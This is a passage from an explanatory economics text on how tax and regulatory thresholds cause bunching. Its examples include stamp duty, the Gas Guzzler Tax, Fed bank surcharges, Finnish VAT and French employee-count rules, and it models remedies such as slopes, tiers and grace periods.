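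Britain made the same change for commercial property in March 2016. Owen, Fradley and Claridge (2021) report in *Responsiveness of commercial transactions to Stamp Duty Land Tax* that sales between £250,000 and £275,000 rose from 857 in the year before to 1,606 in the year after, as the tax in the middle of that band fell from £7,875 to £2,625. Sales between £150,000 and £160,000 fell from 1,806 to 667, although the tax fell there too, so something besides buyers' tax bills must have affected the counts.

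### What the reform cost

Buyers in the new phase-in ranges paid less than before, as in the invented example. HMRC's *Preliminary Assessment of the 2014 Residential SDLT Slice Reforms* (2016) estimates that the first year's tax was £657 million less than it would have been on the same sales under the old rules. The loss would have been larger if the government had not raised the tax on most homes above about £937,000. HMRC counted 18,700 sales above £1 million in both the year before the reform and the year after, and the tax from them rose by 15%. Sales above £2 million fell by 7%.

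Under the slope, buyers still paid a tax when they moved. Scanlon and colleagues argue that the reform removed the artificial gaps in prices but did not fundamentally change the deterrent to moving, which grew for expensive homes. Later measurements suggest that this deterrent is stronger than officials had thought. The OBR's *Residential SDLT elasticities* (2017) found that sales responded about twice as strongly to the overall tax rate as the forecasts for the reform had assumed. The updated figures imply that an extra percentage point of tax cuts sales by 5% to 7% in the first year.

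In Scotland, the move to the new tax increased sales of homes between £125,000 and £380,000 by 17% to 29% compared with cheaper homes whose tax did not change. Most homes in that range were now taxed less. Above £380,000, where the tax went up, Borbely found a clear fall in sales only among the most expensive homes. The Scottish government changed the rates along with the structure, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the slope. But they suggest that a government can recover some of the cost of a slope from buyers of more expensive homes without losing many sales.

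In 2017 the British government reintroduced one of the jumps. It exempted first-time buyers from tax on the first £300,000 of the price and charged them 5% on the rest, but only if the home cost £500,000 or less. According to the OBR's *A new tax relief for first time buyers*, a first-time buyer who paid £500,001 would owe £5,000 more than one who paid £500,000, the same jump that the reform had removed at that price three years earlier. The government could instead have withdrawn the relief gradually, for example between £500,000 and £550,000. This would have added 10 pence of tax for each pound of the price in that range, and buyers within it would have kept part of the relief.

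### A jump in time

Even a smooth schedule has a start date, which can lead buyers to rush or delay a purchase. The British reform gave them almost no time to do either, because it took effect at midnight on the day the government announced it. According to the OBR, buyers who had already exchanged contracts could use whichever schedule was cheaper.

The Scottish government announced its final rates on 21 January 2015 and introduced them on 1 April. For ten weeks, anyone buying a home for more than about £333,000 could save up to nearly 4% of the price by completing before April. Borbely calls this a time notch. In March, sales in that price range were about three times what he would have expected. Buyers of cheaper homes had a reason to wait, though waiting saved them only about £400 on average, and sales between £145,000 and £333,000 were 16% to 17% below the expected number in February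 and March. He estimates the lost tax at £18.4 million, or about £7 million counting only sales that moved from one month to another.

Borbely doubts that Scotland can easily avoid this. The British government adjusts its annual grant to Scotland for the tax that Scotland expects to raise, so the Scottish government has to publish its plans months ahead.

The rush before April was larger than the lull after it. Borbely counted 1,104 extra sales of expensive homes in March and only 423 missing over the next three months. The same thing happened on a larger scale in England and Northern Ireland, where a temporary cut in stamp duty expired at the end of March 2025, a date the government had set well in advance. Neidle (2026), in *Why do we still have stamp duty?*, had modeled a drop of 20,000 sales over the year around the deadline, compared with the year before, but found a rise of 85,000.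 He suggests the deadline may have brought forward purchases from much later, or persuaded people to buy who otherwise wouldn't have.

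## Splitting one line into several tiers

A legislature that doesn't want a sliding formula can split one large jump into several smaller ones. Suppose it replaces the $20 million duty at size 100 with a $10 million duty at size 100 and a further $10 million at size 200. Developers then avoid a range of 10 units above each line ($10 million divided by $1 million per unit). Those with a natural size of 100 to 110 stop just under 100, and those with a natural size of 200 to 210 stop just under 200.

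The developer of natural size 90 is unaffected. The developer of natural size 110 is at the break-even point, but it grows because it keeps $100 million at full size, slightly more than it would keep just under the line. The developer of natural size 150 now spends $10 million on the duty and keeps $140 million.

### The arithmetic of smaller steps

If there is one developer at each whole-number natural size, ten stop at each line, so the total is twenty, the same as under the single notch. But each gives up at most about ten units, while some gave up almost twenty before, so the total output lost falls from about 190 units to about 90.

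The same thing happens with more steps. Let h be the number of developers per unit of natural size, and let J and g again be the jump in cost and the gain per unit. At a single notch, h × J/g developers stop short, and on average each gives up half of J/g units:

lost output = h(J/g)²/2

With N equal steps, each jump is J/N, so each avoided range is only one part in N as wide. The loss at each line is one part in N², and there are N lines:

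lost output = N × h(J/Ng)²/2 = (1/N) × h(J/g)²/2

Four steps of $5 million would therefore cut the loss to a quarter, and ten steps of $2 million would cut it to a tenth. Twenty developers would still stop short in either case, so a researcher who counted only the developers just below the lines would see no improvement.

This result depends on several assumptions, the first being that the steps are far enough apart. If the two $10 million steps come at 100 and 105, a developer of natural size 118 keeps $98 million at full size, about $95 million just under 105 and almost $100 million just under 100. So it stops just under 100, as it did with the single notch, and so does every developer of natural size up to 120. The steps must be more than J/(Ng) apart, which is 10 units here. A slope must meet the same condition.

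The formula also assumes that natural sizes are evenly spread. Suppose there are three developers per unit around size 200 but still one per unit around 100. Ten developers stop at the first line and thirty at the second, and the output lost is about the same as under the single notch at 100. If hardly any developers are near 200, the loss falls to about a quarter of that. A legislature that knows where developers cluster can put the larger jumps elsewhere. In the first case, steps of $15 million at 100 and $5 million at 200 would lose about a quarter less output than two equal steps.

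Finally, the formula assumes that developers have zero elasticity. In Kleven and Waseem's model with an elasticity of 0.1, developers with a natural size of up to about 119 stop at the first line, and those from 200 to about 225 stop at the second. About 44 developers stop short, compared with 31 at the single notch, but the total number of units they give up is roughly the same. When the effort they save is counted, the two steps reduce developers' losses from stopping short by about a third.

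Tiers may also mean that less of the duty gets done. Developers of natural size 100 to 219 spend $2 billion on the duty under the single notch, but $1.2 billion with steps at 100 and 200, because most developers between the lines now owe half as much. Putting the steps closer together, at 90 and 110, avoids this. Developers then spend $2.2 billion, and the output lost is still about 90 units. But developers of natural size 90 to 99, which used to be exempt, now shrink to just under 90.

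Somebody has to define and police each category, so hundreds of small steps may be impractical even if smaller steps are better. In *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017) show that when a tax authority can run only a limited number of categories, its best available system generally includes notches.

### The Gas Guzzler Tax

The American Gas Guzzler Tax comes close to the many-step ideal. Since 1991 the tax has been zero on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or better and $1,000 on one rated just below that. It rises again at each further mile per gallon lost, until it reaches $7,700 for cars rated below 12.5. The schedule has eleven jumps, each between $300 and $1,300.

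In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) looked for signs that carmakers respond to these lines. A manufacturer settles a car's engine, weight and shape years in advance and learns the car's exact rating only when it tests a prototype. It can still make small changes at that stage, such as fitting lighter parts, using a slicker lubricant or adding a spoiler. Some manual cars force the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Many people believe manufacturers do this to reduce the tax.

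The lines between tax tiers fall at ratings ending in .5. Among taxed models from 1991 to 2009, 150 had ratings ending in .5, which put them just inside the lower-tax tier, and 99 had ratings ending in .4, just inside the higher-tax one. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Sallee and Slemrod found no such pattern among light trucks, which are exempt, or among cars efficient enough to owe no tax. Models that sold in larger numbers were more likely to be on the lower-tax side of a line, as expected if a redesign has a fixed cost.

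The response was strongest at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax begins. Of the models within one mile per gallon of that line, 82% were above it, compared with the 57% predicted from the rest of the distribution. The tax jumps more there than at most of the other lines, but Sallee and Slemrod suggest that manufacturers may also want to keep the official "gas guzzler" label off their cars.

Canada provides a test with better timing, because in March 2007 its government surprised carmakers with stepped taxes and rebates based on fuel consumption when the 2007 models were already in production. Of the 46 models whose tax or rebate changed in the next model year, 41 moved to a more favorable band. Sallee and Slemrod also looked at models that had been just short of a better band and whose fuel consumption then changed. Twenty-six of them ended up at the line or within 0.2 liters per 100 kilometers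 of it on the better side, and three ended up within the same distance on the worse side.

This bunching is wasteful, even though the tax is meant to encourage more efficient cars, because the steps reward some improvements too much and others not at all. Sallee and Slemrod assume that each extra mile per gallon is worth $800 to society, about the average rate of the tax. A smooth tax would reward every improvement at that rate. Under the steps, with an average jump of $800, a car a tenth of a mile per gallon short of a line earns the whole $800 by gaining that tenth. That is a rate of $8,000 per mile per gallon, so its manufacturer will make changes that cost up to ten times what they are worth to society. A car already on the line earns nothing by gaining half a mile per gallon, so its manufacturer will pass up changes that would be well worth making.

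The net social gain from these late changes is approximately

(e − τ/2) × ΔX

Here e is the social value of one mile per gallon, τ is the average reward per mile per gallon for the changes manufacturers make, and ΔX is the total improvement. The reward is halved because manufacturers make any change that costs less than the reward, so the average change costs about half of it. The gain is negative whenever the average reward is more than twice the social value. In the final version of the study, published in 2012, the average reward was $4,720 and the optimal reward was $800, as Slemrod reports. The net loss was five times as large as the gain from a smooth incentive. The 2010 draft had slightly different figures, with a loss of $10.50 per car compared with a gain of $2.70 from a smooth incentive.

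This estimate covers only last-minute changes, not the tax's effect on which engines carmakers develop or which cars people buy, so it doesn't show that the tax as a whole did harm. It also compares the steps with a smooth schedule rather than a single threshold. If the whole $7,700 tax applied to every car below 22.5 miles per gallon, raising a car from 22.4 to 22.5 would save $7,700, or $77,000 per mile per gallon.

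Carmakers respond to steps even when no tax depends on them. Labels on new American cars show fuel economy in whole numbers, so a highway rating of 29.49 becomes 29 and one of 29.50 becomes 30. Sallee and Slemrod found 791 highway ratings just above a rounding point and 633 just below.

### Weight classes in Japan

A carmaker that improves a car just enough to cross a Gas Guzzler line still saves some fuel. In Japan, the government set a minimum fuel economy for each weight class, with easier targets for heavier cars. This encouraged carmakers to add enough weight to move a car into the next class, even though heavier cars use more fuel.

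Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found cars bunched at the weights where the target dropped. They estimate that the rule led carmakers to add an average of 110 kilograms to 10% of Japanese vehicles. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the purpose of the standard, and they are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Their back-of-the-envelope estimate, based on traffic deaths and the value of a statistical life, is that the added weight costs around $1 billion a year.

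Smaller steps would reduce the incentive to add weight just to reach the next class, but manufacturers would still gain from extra weight as long as heavier cars get easier targets. The American fuel standard has a similar flaw, although it uses a smooth schedule. Since 2012, cars with a larger area between their wheels have had lower targets, which gives manufacturers a reason to make every car a little larger.

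There is still a case for adjusting the target to the car, because a single target may be cheap for a small car to meet and very expensive for a large one. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based standard was more efficient than a uniform one when each car had to comply separately. A uniform standard with trading was more efficient still, because trading evens out the costs without rewarding extra weight. Manufacturers that can make improvements cheaply make more of them and sell the surplus to others.

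### Capital surcharges on the largest banks

Banking regulators have a similar problem. The eight American banks whose failure would most endanger the financial system must hold extra capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The requirement is a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, and depends on a score for how much damage the bank's failure might do.

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) explains how the central bank sets this surcharge. Each bank gets two scores, both based on its size, complexity, links to other financial firms and business abroad. The international score also includes how hard the bank would be to replace, and the American score includes its reliance on short-term borrowing from markets. Each score determines a surcharge, and the bank must meet the higher one.

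The surcharge on the American score rises in tiers 100 points wide. A score of 130 to 229 brings a surcharge of 1%, and each further tier adds half a percentage point. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs another $5 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230. The bank keeps that money, but it has to fund more of its business with shareholders' money, which banks generally regard as more expensive than debt.

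The Federal Reserve chose wide tiers in 2015 so that modest changes in a bank's business would not usually change its surcharge. It has since observed that American banks' scores tend to cluster near the top of a tier, especially at year-end. Many of the inputs are measured only on December 31, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking parts of its business for a few days and then letting them grow back. The Federal Reserve cites a 2020 analysis by Berry, Khan and Rezende, who found that banks subject to the surcharge reduced the face value of their privately traded derivatives at year-end by more than other banks did. The Federal Reserve adds that such year-end patterns can disrupt trading in some financial markets.

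In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed narrowing the tiers for the American score to 20 points, with each adding a tenth of a percentage point. The steps would be a fifth as large and five times as frequent. By the arithmetic above, this should cut the loss from banks stopping short to about a fifth, if scores would otherwise be evenly spread and banks are as rigid as the hypothetical developers. Banks would also report averages for inputs that they could otherwise adjust for a single day. This deals with temporary reductions more directly, since a bank that shrinks for three days in December barely changes its average for the year.

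Banks near the top of a tier risked higher requirements. According to *Six US G-Sibs face higher surcharges under Fed's proposals*, the 2023 changes together could have raised the requirements of JP Morgan, Citi and Bank of America by 0.3 percentage points each.

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve withdrew that proposal and issued a new one, which has the same narrower steps and again uses averages. It would average daily values for derivatives and other easily traded positions, and monthly values for assets that are harder to value. The table compares the surcharges on the American score.

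| Score | Current surcharge | Proposed surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 229 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 230 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 280 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 329 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 330 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

A bank in the middle of a current tier would owe the same percentage as before, and one at the top would owe slightly more. But the 2026 proposal also divides most of the weights in the American score by 1.2, to allow for growth in the economy and the financial system, and adjusts them each year after that. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* puts the projected average surcharge at 2.3%, down from 2.7%. If the rule takes effect, a fall in surcharges won't by itself show that the narrower steps worked, because the lower weights would have reduced surcharges anyway.

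In early December 2026, the Federal Reserve was still preparing to complete the proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Meanwhile, Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six of the banks faced higher surcharges under the American rules than under the international standard.

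The new version would keep some large jumps. The tiers for the international score would stay 100 points wide, to match the rules in other countries, so a bank whose international score produces the higher surcharge would still face the old steps. The surcharge would also still begin at an international score of 130. A bank whose score rises from 129 to 130 would go from no surcharge to at least 1%, a jump ten times as large as each of the new steps above it.

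## Duties that cannot be divided

Stamp duty, the Gas Guzzler Tax and bank capital requirements are amounts of money, so a legislature can make each step as small as it likes. It can't divide a task such as registering with the tax office, which brings the same forms however much a business sells. In Finland, registered companies must file a VAT return for every tax period, even if they sold nothing, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's *VAT for small-scale businesses*.

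Slemrod concludes that "notches are inevitable" for duties like this. Some countries let firms below a certain size use a simplified VAT, and he finds it hard to imagine a continuous range of rules between the simplified version and the ordinary one. He also cites Schedule M-3, a detailed reconciliation of a company's accounting profit with its taxable income. American corporations have to file it only if they have more than $10 million of assets, and filing a fraction of it would not be useful.

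A legislature can make a task smaller, for example by shortening a form or requiring it once a year instead of every month, but some costs stay fixed. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, count learning regulations and establishing relationships with regulators among the fixed costs of setting up a compliance system. Bradford argues for exempting small firms because of fixed costs, so a sliding scale can't remove the costs that best justify a threshold.

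### The example with a filing cost

Suppose $5 million of the $20 million duty is the cost of registering, learning the rules and filing, which every developer of size 100 or more bears in full. The legislature spreads the other $15 million evenly over sizes 100 to 150. Each unit of growth in that range adds $0.3 million to the duty and leaves the developer $0.7 million better off. A developer needs about 7.1 units of growth (5 divided by 0.7) to earn back the $5 million, so those of natural size up to about 107 still stop just under 100.

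The developer of natural size 110 grows to full size, spends $5 million on filing and $3 million on the rest of the duty, and keeps $102 million. If there is one developer at each whole-number natural size, eight stop short and together give up about 28 units, compared with about 190 under the single notch. In Kleven and Waseem's model with an elasticity of 0.1, developers of natural size up to about 120 stop short, compared with 131 under the single notch.

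In general, let F be the fixed part of the full duty D, and let W and g again be the width of the phase-in range and the gain per unit. The avoided range is then

F ÷ [g − (D − F)/W]

units wide, provided that W is at least D/g, the minimum width for a slope without a fixed cost. At that minimum, 20 units here, the avoided range is as wide as under the notch. A wider slope shrinks the avoided range towards F/g, which is 5 units, but no slope can make it narrower than that.

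### Finland changes the tax, then the paperwork

Finland changed the two parts of its VAT burden six years apart, so Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2016) could separate the effects of each in *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms*. From 1995 to 2015, Finnish businesses had to register for VAT once their annual sales exceeded 8,500 euros. About 90% of firms near this line had a single owner, and more than half of the owners had a taxable income below 10,000 euros. Firms below the line still had to report their sales for income tax, so the tax register covers firms on both sides.

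Until the end of 2003, a firm whose sales crossed the threshold owed VAT on all its sales, less the VAT on its purchases. At the standard rate of 22%, a firm with sales of 10,000 euros and no deductible purchases paid 2,200 euros. In 2004 a relief scheme began phasing the tax in, with the full amount due at sales of 20,000 euros (22,500 from 2005). The same firm now owed about 250 euros. Within the phase-in range, each further euro of sales added between 13 and 57 cents of tax, so extra sales always brought in more than they added in tax.

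Before 2010, firms had to file a VAT report every month and apply for the relief on a separate form. From 2010, firms with sales below 25,000 euros filed once a year and claimed the relief by ticking a box on the ordinary return.

The table shows the excess of firms just below the line in each period, as a multiple of the number expected in a 100-euro band of sales.

| Period | Tax at the line | Paperwork | Excess |
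|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Jump | Monthly reports | 3.63 |
| 2004–2009 | Slope | Monthly reports and a form for the relief | 3.42 |
| 2010–2013 | Slope | Yearly report with a box to tick | 2.08 |

The excess fell by 0.21 in 2004, with a standard error of 0.24, so the fall could easily be chance. In 2010 it fell by 1.35, more than five times the standard error. If firms had been responding to the tax and stayed as responsive, the excess should have dropped to about 0.9 in 2004. It also didn't fall gradually over the following years, as it would have if owners had slowly learned about the relief and adjusted.

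Low take-up may also explain the lack of response in 2004. Only about 30% of firms just above the line claimed the relief in 2004 and 2007, compared with about 60% after the 2010 reform. Firms that didn't know about the relief, or didn't think it worth claiming, still faced the old notch. Some of the fall in 2010 may therefore have happened because more firms claimed the relief and so faced the slope instead. Harju and colleagues accept that awareness played a part, but they have other evidence that doesn't depend on it.

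### Hairdressers and volunteers

From 2007 to 2011, Finland cut the VAT rate for hairdressers from 22% to 8% but left beauty salons at the standard rate. If the tax caused the bunching, hairdressers should have bunched less after the cut. Their excess did fall, from 7.25 to 6.10, but the excess among beauty salons fell slightly more, from 6.11 to 4.83. The difference between the two changes is 0.12, with a standard error of 1.07. The samples are small, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect of the tax.

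A second check uses firms that registered voluntarily while still below the line. Registration lets a firm reclaim the VAT on its purchases, and some owners think it makes the business look more established. From 2004 the relief refunded all the VAT these firms owed, but they still had to file returns. Crossing 8,500 euros therefore started the tax without adding any paperwork, and these firms showed no detectable bunching. The estimated excess is 0.16, with a standard error of 0.21. However, volunteers aren't typical, because many of them sell to other businesses, which can reclaim the VAT, so they may have cared less about the tax.

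The share of firms below the line that registered voluntarily rose from 45% to 55% after 2010, as one would expect if paperwork had been putting them off registering.

Since 2010, Finnish firms have also had to report quarterly once their sales pass 25,000 euros, and monthly once they pass 50,000. Harju and colleagues found no bunching at either line. It seems that filing more often adds little burden for a firm that already files, and that most of the burden comes from entering the system. The owner has to learn the rules and show VAT separately on every receipt and invoice. These findings make it harder to explain why the 2010 reform worked, since less frequent filing was one of its two changes. The other, a simpler way of claiming the relief, may have mattered more, but both took effect at once.

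### What the paperwork cost

The firm that shrank the most to stay below the Finnish line gave up about 2,800 euros of sales. Harju and colleagues estimate the net value of those sales at around 1,600 euros, and treat this as the yearly cost of complying with VAT. That is nearly a fifth of sales at the line, about the same proportion as the duty in the invented example. Surveys of firms typically put the cost at 600 to 800 euros. To reach their higher figure, they assume that paperwork explains the whole response. The figure also comes from the firm that shrank the most, so if VAT is more trouble for some owners than for others, the typical cost is probably lower.

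A cost that no slope can remove is a reason to move the line up. Keen and Mintz published a formula in 2004 for the level of sales at which taxing a firm becomes worthwhile:

z* = (δA + C) ÷ [(δ − 1)τN]

Here C is the firm's compliance cost, A is the tax office's cost per firm, τ is the VAT rate, N is the share of sales that is value added, and δ is the cost to society of raising one euro of tax. Using 1,600 euros for C, 320 for A, 24% for τ, 70% for N and 1.3 for δ gives a threshold of 40,000 euros, four times the 10,000 that Finland adopted in 2016. The threshold depends heavily on the compliance cost. Using the surveys' figure of about 700 euros for C, and reducing A in proportion, gives 17,500 euros.

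The Finnish firms appear to have sold less rather than hidden sales. If they had been hiding sales, those just below the line would have had more equity and higher wage bills than other firms declaring similar sales. But equity rose smoothly across the line, and wages jumped by only 56 euros. Owners of partnerships and companies just below the line were somewhat more likely to have several firms, which suggests that a few did split their businesses. But most small Finnish firms are sole proprietorships, and a person can have only one. Trade that was entirely off the books would not show up in these figures.

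Firms below the line also tended to stay there. Almost 25% of those in the 1,000-euro band just under it were in the same band a year later, compared with about 10% in nearby bands. In labor-intensive industries between 2005 and 2013, Finnish firms below the line had average sales growth of about zero, while firms of the same size in Sweden, which had a similar VAT but no threshold, grew by 10% to 15% a year. Above the phase-in range, firms in the two countries grew at similar rates. The comparison is only descriptive, and other differences between the two countries' smallest firms could explain part of the gap.

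The breakdown by type of owner is less convincing. Harju and colleagues conclude that owners with incomes below 10,000 euros responded most to the simpler paperwork, because their excess fell from 4.46 to −0.43. But these owners make up about half of the sample, and the other income groups had an excess of 1.7 to 2.5 after the reform, which is hard to reconcile with an overall excess of 2.08.

These estimates come from the 2016 working paper. The published version, *Compliance costs vs. tax incentives* (Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen, 2019), reaches the same conclusion. It uses data up to 2015, according to Watson (*New Research Shows Small Firms Value Simplicity More Than Tax Relief*).

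### The end of the Finnish slope

Harju proposed granting the relief without requiring firms to apply, in *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small*, a press release from VATT, the research institute where the study's authors worked. Finland instead abolished the relief on 1 January 2025, when it brought its rules into line with a new EU directive, and raised the threshold from 15,000 to 20,000 euros. The Finnish Tax Administration's *VAT rules for small business will change* explains that a firm now owes VAT only from the day it exceeds the threshold, whereas before it owed VAT on the whole accounting period.

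That removes most of the jump in the first year. But the firm must stay registered until at least the end of the next calendar year, and it then owes VAT on everything it sells. An owner who expects steady sales of 21,000 euros a year therefore faces a notch again. Monthly filing is now the default, though small companies can apply to file quarterly or yearly.

If the 2016 findings still hold, removing the sliding scale should make little difference. They may not hold at the new threshold, because the jump in tax grows as the threshold rises, while the cost of paperwork stays about the same. At 20,000 euros, the jump is more than twice what it would be at 8,500.

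Britain's VAT threshold is much higher still. It was £85,000 when Liu, Lockwood and colleagues studied it in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*. They expect compliance costs to matter less there than in Finland, partly because the threshold is higher and partly because British VAT is relatively simple. On average, 43% of the companies below the threshold had registered anyway, but others bunched just under it. Among companies unlikely to register voluntarily, bunching was stronger for those that sold mainly to consumers and those that bought few supplies. The tax itself costs such companies the most, because their customers can't reclaim it and they have little VAT of their own to reclaim. For them, a sliding scale might work better than it did in Finland. Liu and colleagues also found some evidence that part of the bunching came from companies under-reporting their sales.

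### Hiding from the auditors in Spain

In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors companies with more than 6 million euros in revenue, and companies bunch just below that line. Those that cross it face more frequent audits and more information requirements, according to *The Efficiency Costs of Tax Enforcement* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2012).

Companies might stay below the line just to avoid the paperwork of information requirements, so the bunching alone doesn't prove that they had anything to hide. But the final version of the study, *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018), found a stronger response in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. In those sectors, auditors with time to check can compare one company's invoices with another's, so closer monitoring is a greater threat to a company that hides sales. According to Harju and colleagues,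 the Spanish research attributes the bunching to evasion, and found no bunching at a separate line where the corporate tax rate rises.

A gentler tax schedule or a shorter form would do little for a company that is avoiding an audit. The tax authority can't divide an audit, but it could raise the chance of one gradually with revenue, so that no particular euro of sales brings a large increase in risk.

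The same method can sometimes make an indivisible duty increase gradually with size. Suppose the regulator in the invented example chose by lot which developers must go through the $5 million filing, with the probability rising from zero at size 100 to one at size 150. The filing would then add an average of $0.1 million per unit, bringing the whole duty to $0.4 million per unit, so no developer with zero elasticity would stop at the line. This result assumes that developers choose their size before the draw and care only about the average cost. The lottery also can't spread the cost of learning the rules, since any developer that might be chosen has to know them.

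Firms elsewhere had other reasons for staying below a threshold. Pakistani companies that clustered at the point where a turnover tax gave way to a profit tax were mainly evading tax, according to research by Best and colleagues, cited by Harju and colleagues. Overstating costs lowers a company's tax bill only until it falls to the level of the turnover tax, so a dishonest company has a reason to stop there. In Japan, large firms responded to a new VAT threshold by splitting into smaller ones. Rules that count related firms together address splitting more directly than a sliding scale would.

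### Which part to change

A legislature that knows why actors stay small can choose a remedy that addresses the reason. The table compares two versions of the invented duty, each costing $20 million in total. Most of the cost is a payment in one version and filing in the other. Each entry gives the largest natural size at which a developer still stops just under 100.

| Duty | No change | Spread the payment over 50 units | Halve the filing cost |
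|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million payment, $5 million filing | 120 | about 107 | 117.5 |
| $5 million payment, $15 million filing | 120 | about 117 | 112.5 |

The slope helps far more than simpler filing under the first duty, but a slope of the same width barely helps under the second. Both duties keep exactly the same developers below the line, so counting the developers just below it wouldn't show which duty they faced.

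To separate the causes, a researcher needs actors who bear only one part of the burden, like the Finnish volunteers, or a reform that changes one part at a time, but legislatures often change everything at once. Asking firms directly might help, though the gap between the surveys and the 1,600-euro estimate suggests that their answers may not match their behavior.

Halving the filing cost can also have a drawback if officials rely on the filing to learn about a danger, because they may learn less from a shorter form. A shorter tax return may work just as well as a longer one, since its purpose is to let the state collect the right amount.

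## Delaying duties after the line is crossed

A legislature can also keep a duty the same size but change when it begins. Under a grace period, the duty doesn't apply until some time after an actor crosses the line. The law can instead phase in a duty, for example by requiring registration in the first year and full reporting in the third. It can also use an actor's average size over several years, so that one unusual year doesn't trigger the duty. Unlike a sliding scale, a delay works for duties that can't be divided, such as filing a form, because a company can file the whole form five years later.

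### What a delay is worth

So far the invented developers have chosen their size once. In this section they choose it every year, and both their earnings and the $20 million duty are yearly amounts. A later cost matters less to a developer, because it can earn interest on the money in the meantime and may close before the cost is due. *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) assumes an interest rate of 5% and estimates that about 3% of French firms close each year. Together these rates discount a future cost by about 8% a year.

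If developers can't shrink again once they have grown, a grace period of T years reduces the avoided range from J/g to

(J/g) ÷ 1.08^T

A five-year delay narrows it from 20 units to 13.6. The developer whose natural size is 110 still stops just short of the line, and would cross it only if the delay were longer than nine years.

Phasing in the duty in stages helps even less. If the duty is $5 million in the first year above the line and rises by $5 million a year until it reaches $20 million, the avoided range is still 17.9 units wide. A developer can avoid the higher tiers of a size-based duty by not growing further, but yearly increases apply whether or not it grows.

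A developer that can shrink again has a better option. The one of natural size 110 grows to full size, keeps $110 million a year during the five-year grace period, and drops back below 100 when the duty begins. After that, the threshold keeps it below its natural size, as before.

Whether the cost recurs matters much more than whether it is delayed. If a developer that expected to stay large had to pay the $20 million only once, it would need fewer than two extra units of size to make growing worthwhile, even without a grace period.

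### A counter that resets

Suppose the duty begins only after five consecutive years at or above the line, and a single year below restarts the count. Without this delay, the developer whose natural size is 150 would cross the line and accept the duty. With it, the developer can spend four years at full size, drop to just under 100 for the fifth, and start again. Each drop costs it about $50 million in earnings, while five years of the duty would cost $100 million.

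At a discount rate of 8%, every developer of natural size up to about 180 does better by dipping. If there is one developer at each whole-number size, eighty of them never perform the duty, and together they give up about 630 units in an average year, compared with about 190 under the original notch.

That assumes a developer can shed a third of its size for a year and regain it at no cost, which few real businesses could do. Dropping below the line temporarily is more plausible for developers barely over it. A developer of natural size 105 would lose only five units every fifth year.

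A five-year average removes the reward for briefly dropping below the line. To keep its average under 100 while spending four years at full size, the developer of natural size 110 would have to fall below 60 in the fifth. Its total reduction in size would be as large as if it had stayed just under the line every year, so in the long run developers face the ordinary notch again. But averaging protects developers whose size fluctuates. A developer that is normally at 95 and has one year at 115 averages 99 and owes nothing.

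The table shows what each developer keeps in an average year, once any initial delay is over.

| Natural size | Notch at 100 | Five-year counter that resets | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $90 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| 110 | just under $100 million, by stopping | about $108 million, by dipping | just under $100 million, by stopping |
| 150 | $130 million | about $140 million, by dipping | $130 million |

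### What begins at 50 employees in France

France has tried several of these devices at one line. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, describe the duties that began at 50 employees between 2000 and 2015. The firm had to:

- hold elections for a works council, which the employer must inform before many decisions, and give it premises, a budget of 0.2% of the wage bill and paid time for its members;
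- set up a health and safety committee;
- share profits with its staff, under a formula that applies when profits exceed 5% of equity;
- give staff delegates 15 paid hours a month for their work instead of 10;
- propose a plan to save jobs before making ten or more people redundant within 30 days;
- report its employment contracts to the authorities every month;
- from 2010, reach an agreement or draw up a plan on gender equality.

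Some of these duties already came with a delay. A firm had to hold works council elections only after having at least 50 employees in 12 of the previous 36 months, and it then had a year to comply. The 12 months did not have to be consecutive, so dipping below 50 did not restart the count. A firm could still have avoided the elections by stopping at 11 months, but Askenazy and colleagues found no sign that firms did so.

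### Two estimates of the cost

Gourio and Roys counted 9,916 cases of a firm with 49 employees and 4,140 cases of a firm with 50 in French tax returns from 1994 to 2000. Economists have drawn very different conclusions from that gap.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, start from a power law: on a chart with two logarithmic axes, the number of firms falls with size along a roughly straight line. In France that line breaks at 50 employees, with more firms just below than the pattern implies and fewer just above. From about 59 employees, the line resumes at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues attribute the lower level to a cost that grows with each employee, which they estimate is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor.

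They put the loss to the country at 3.4% of GDP, mostly through unemployment, because French wages can't fall far enough to offset the cost. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3%. The estimated jump in cost at the line is only about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage, because their model produces a negative fixed cost that cancels most of the 2.3% added labor cost on the first 50 workers. They suggest that collecting information for the authorities may help firms run themselves better.

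Gourio and Roys tested whether the cost of crossing the line recurs. If it did, firms that had been large before would avoid the line as much as any others. They avoided it less. Among firms that had previously had more than 55 employees, there were 1.47 firms with 49 employees for each firm with 50, compared with 2.40 among firms overall. The best fit was a one-off cost of about a year of an average employee's salary, plus a payroll tax of 0.04%, which for a firm of 50 comes to a fiftieth of one salary a year. Gourio and Roys think the one-off cost is mostly the time managers spend learning the rules.

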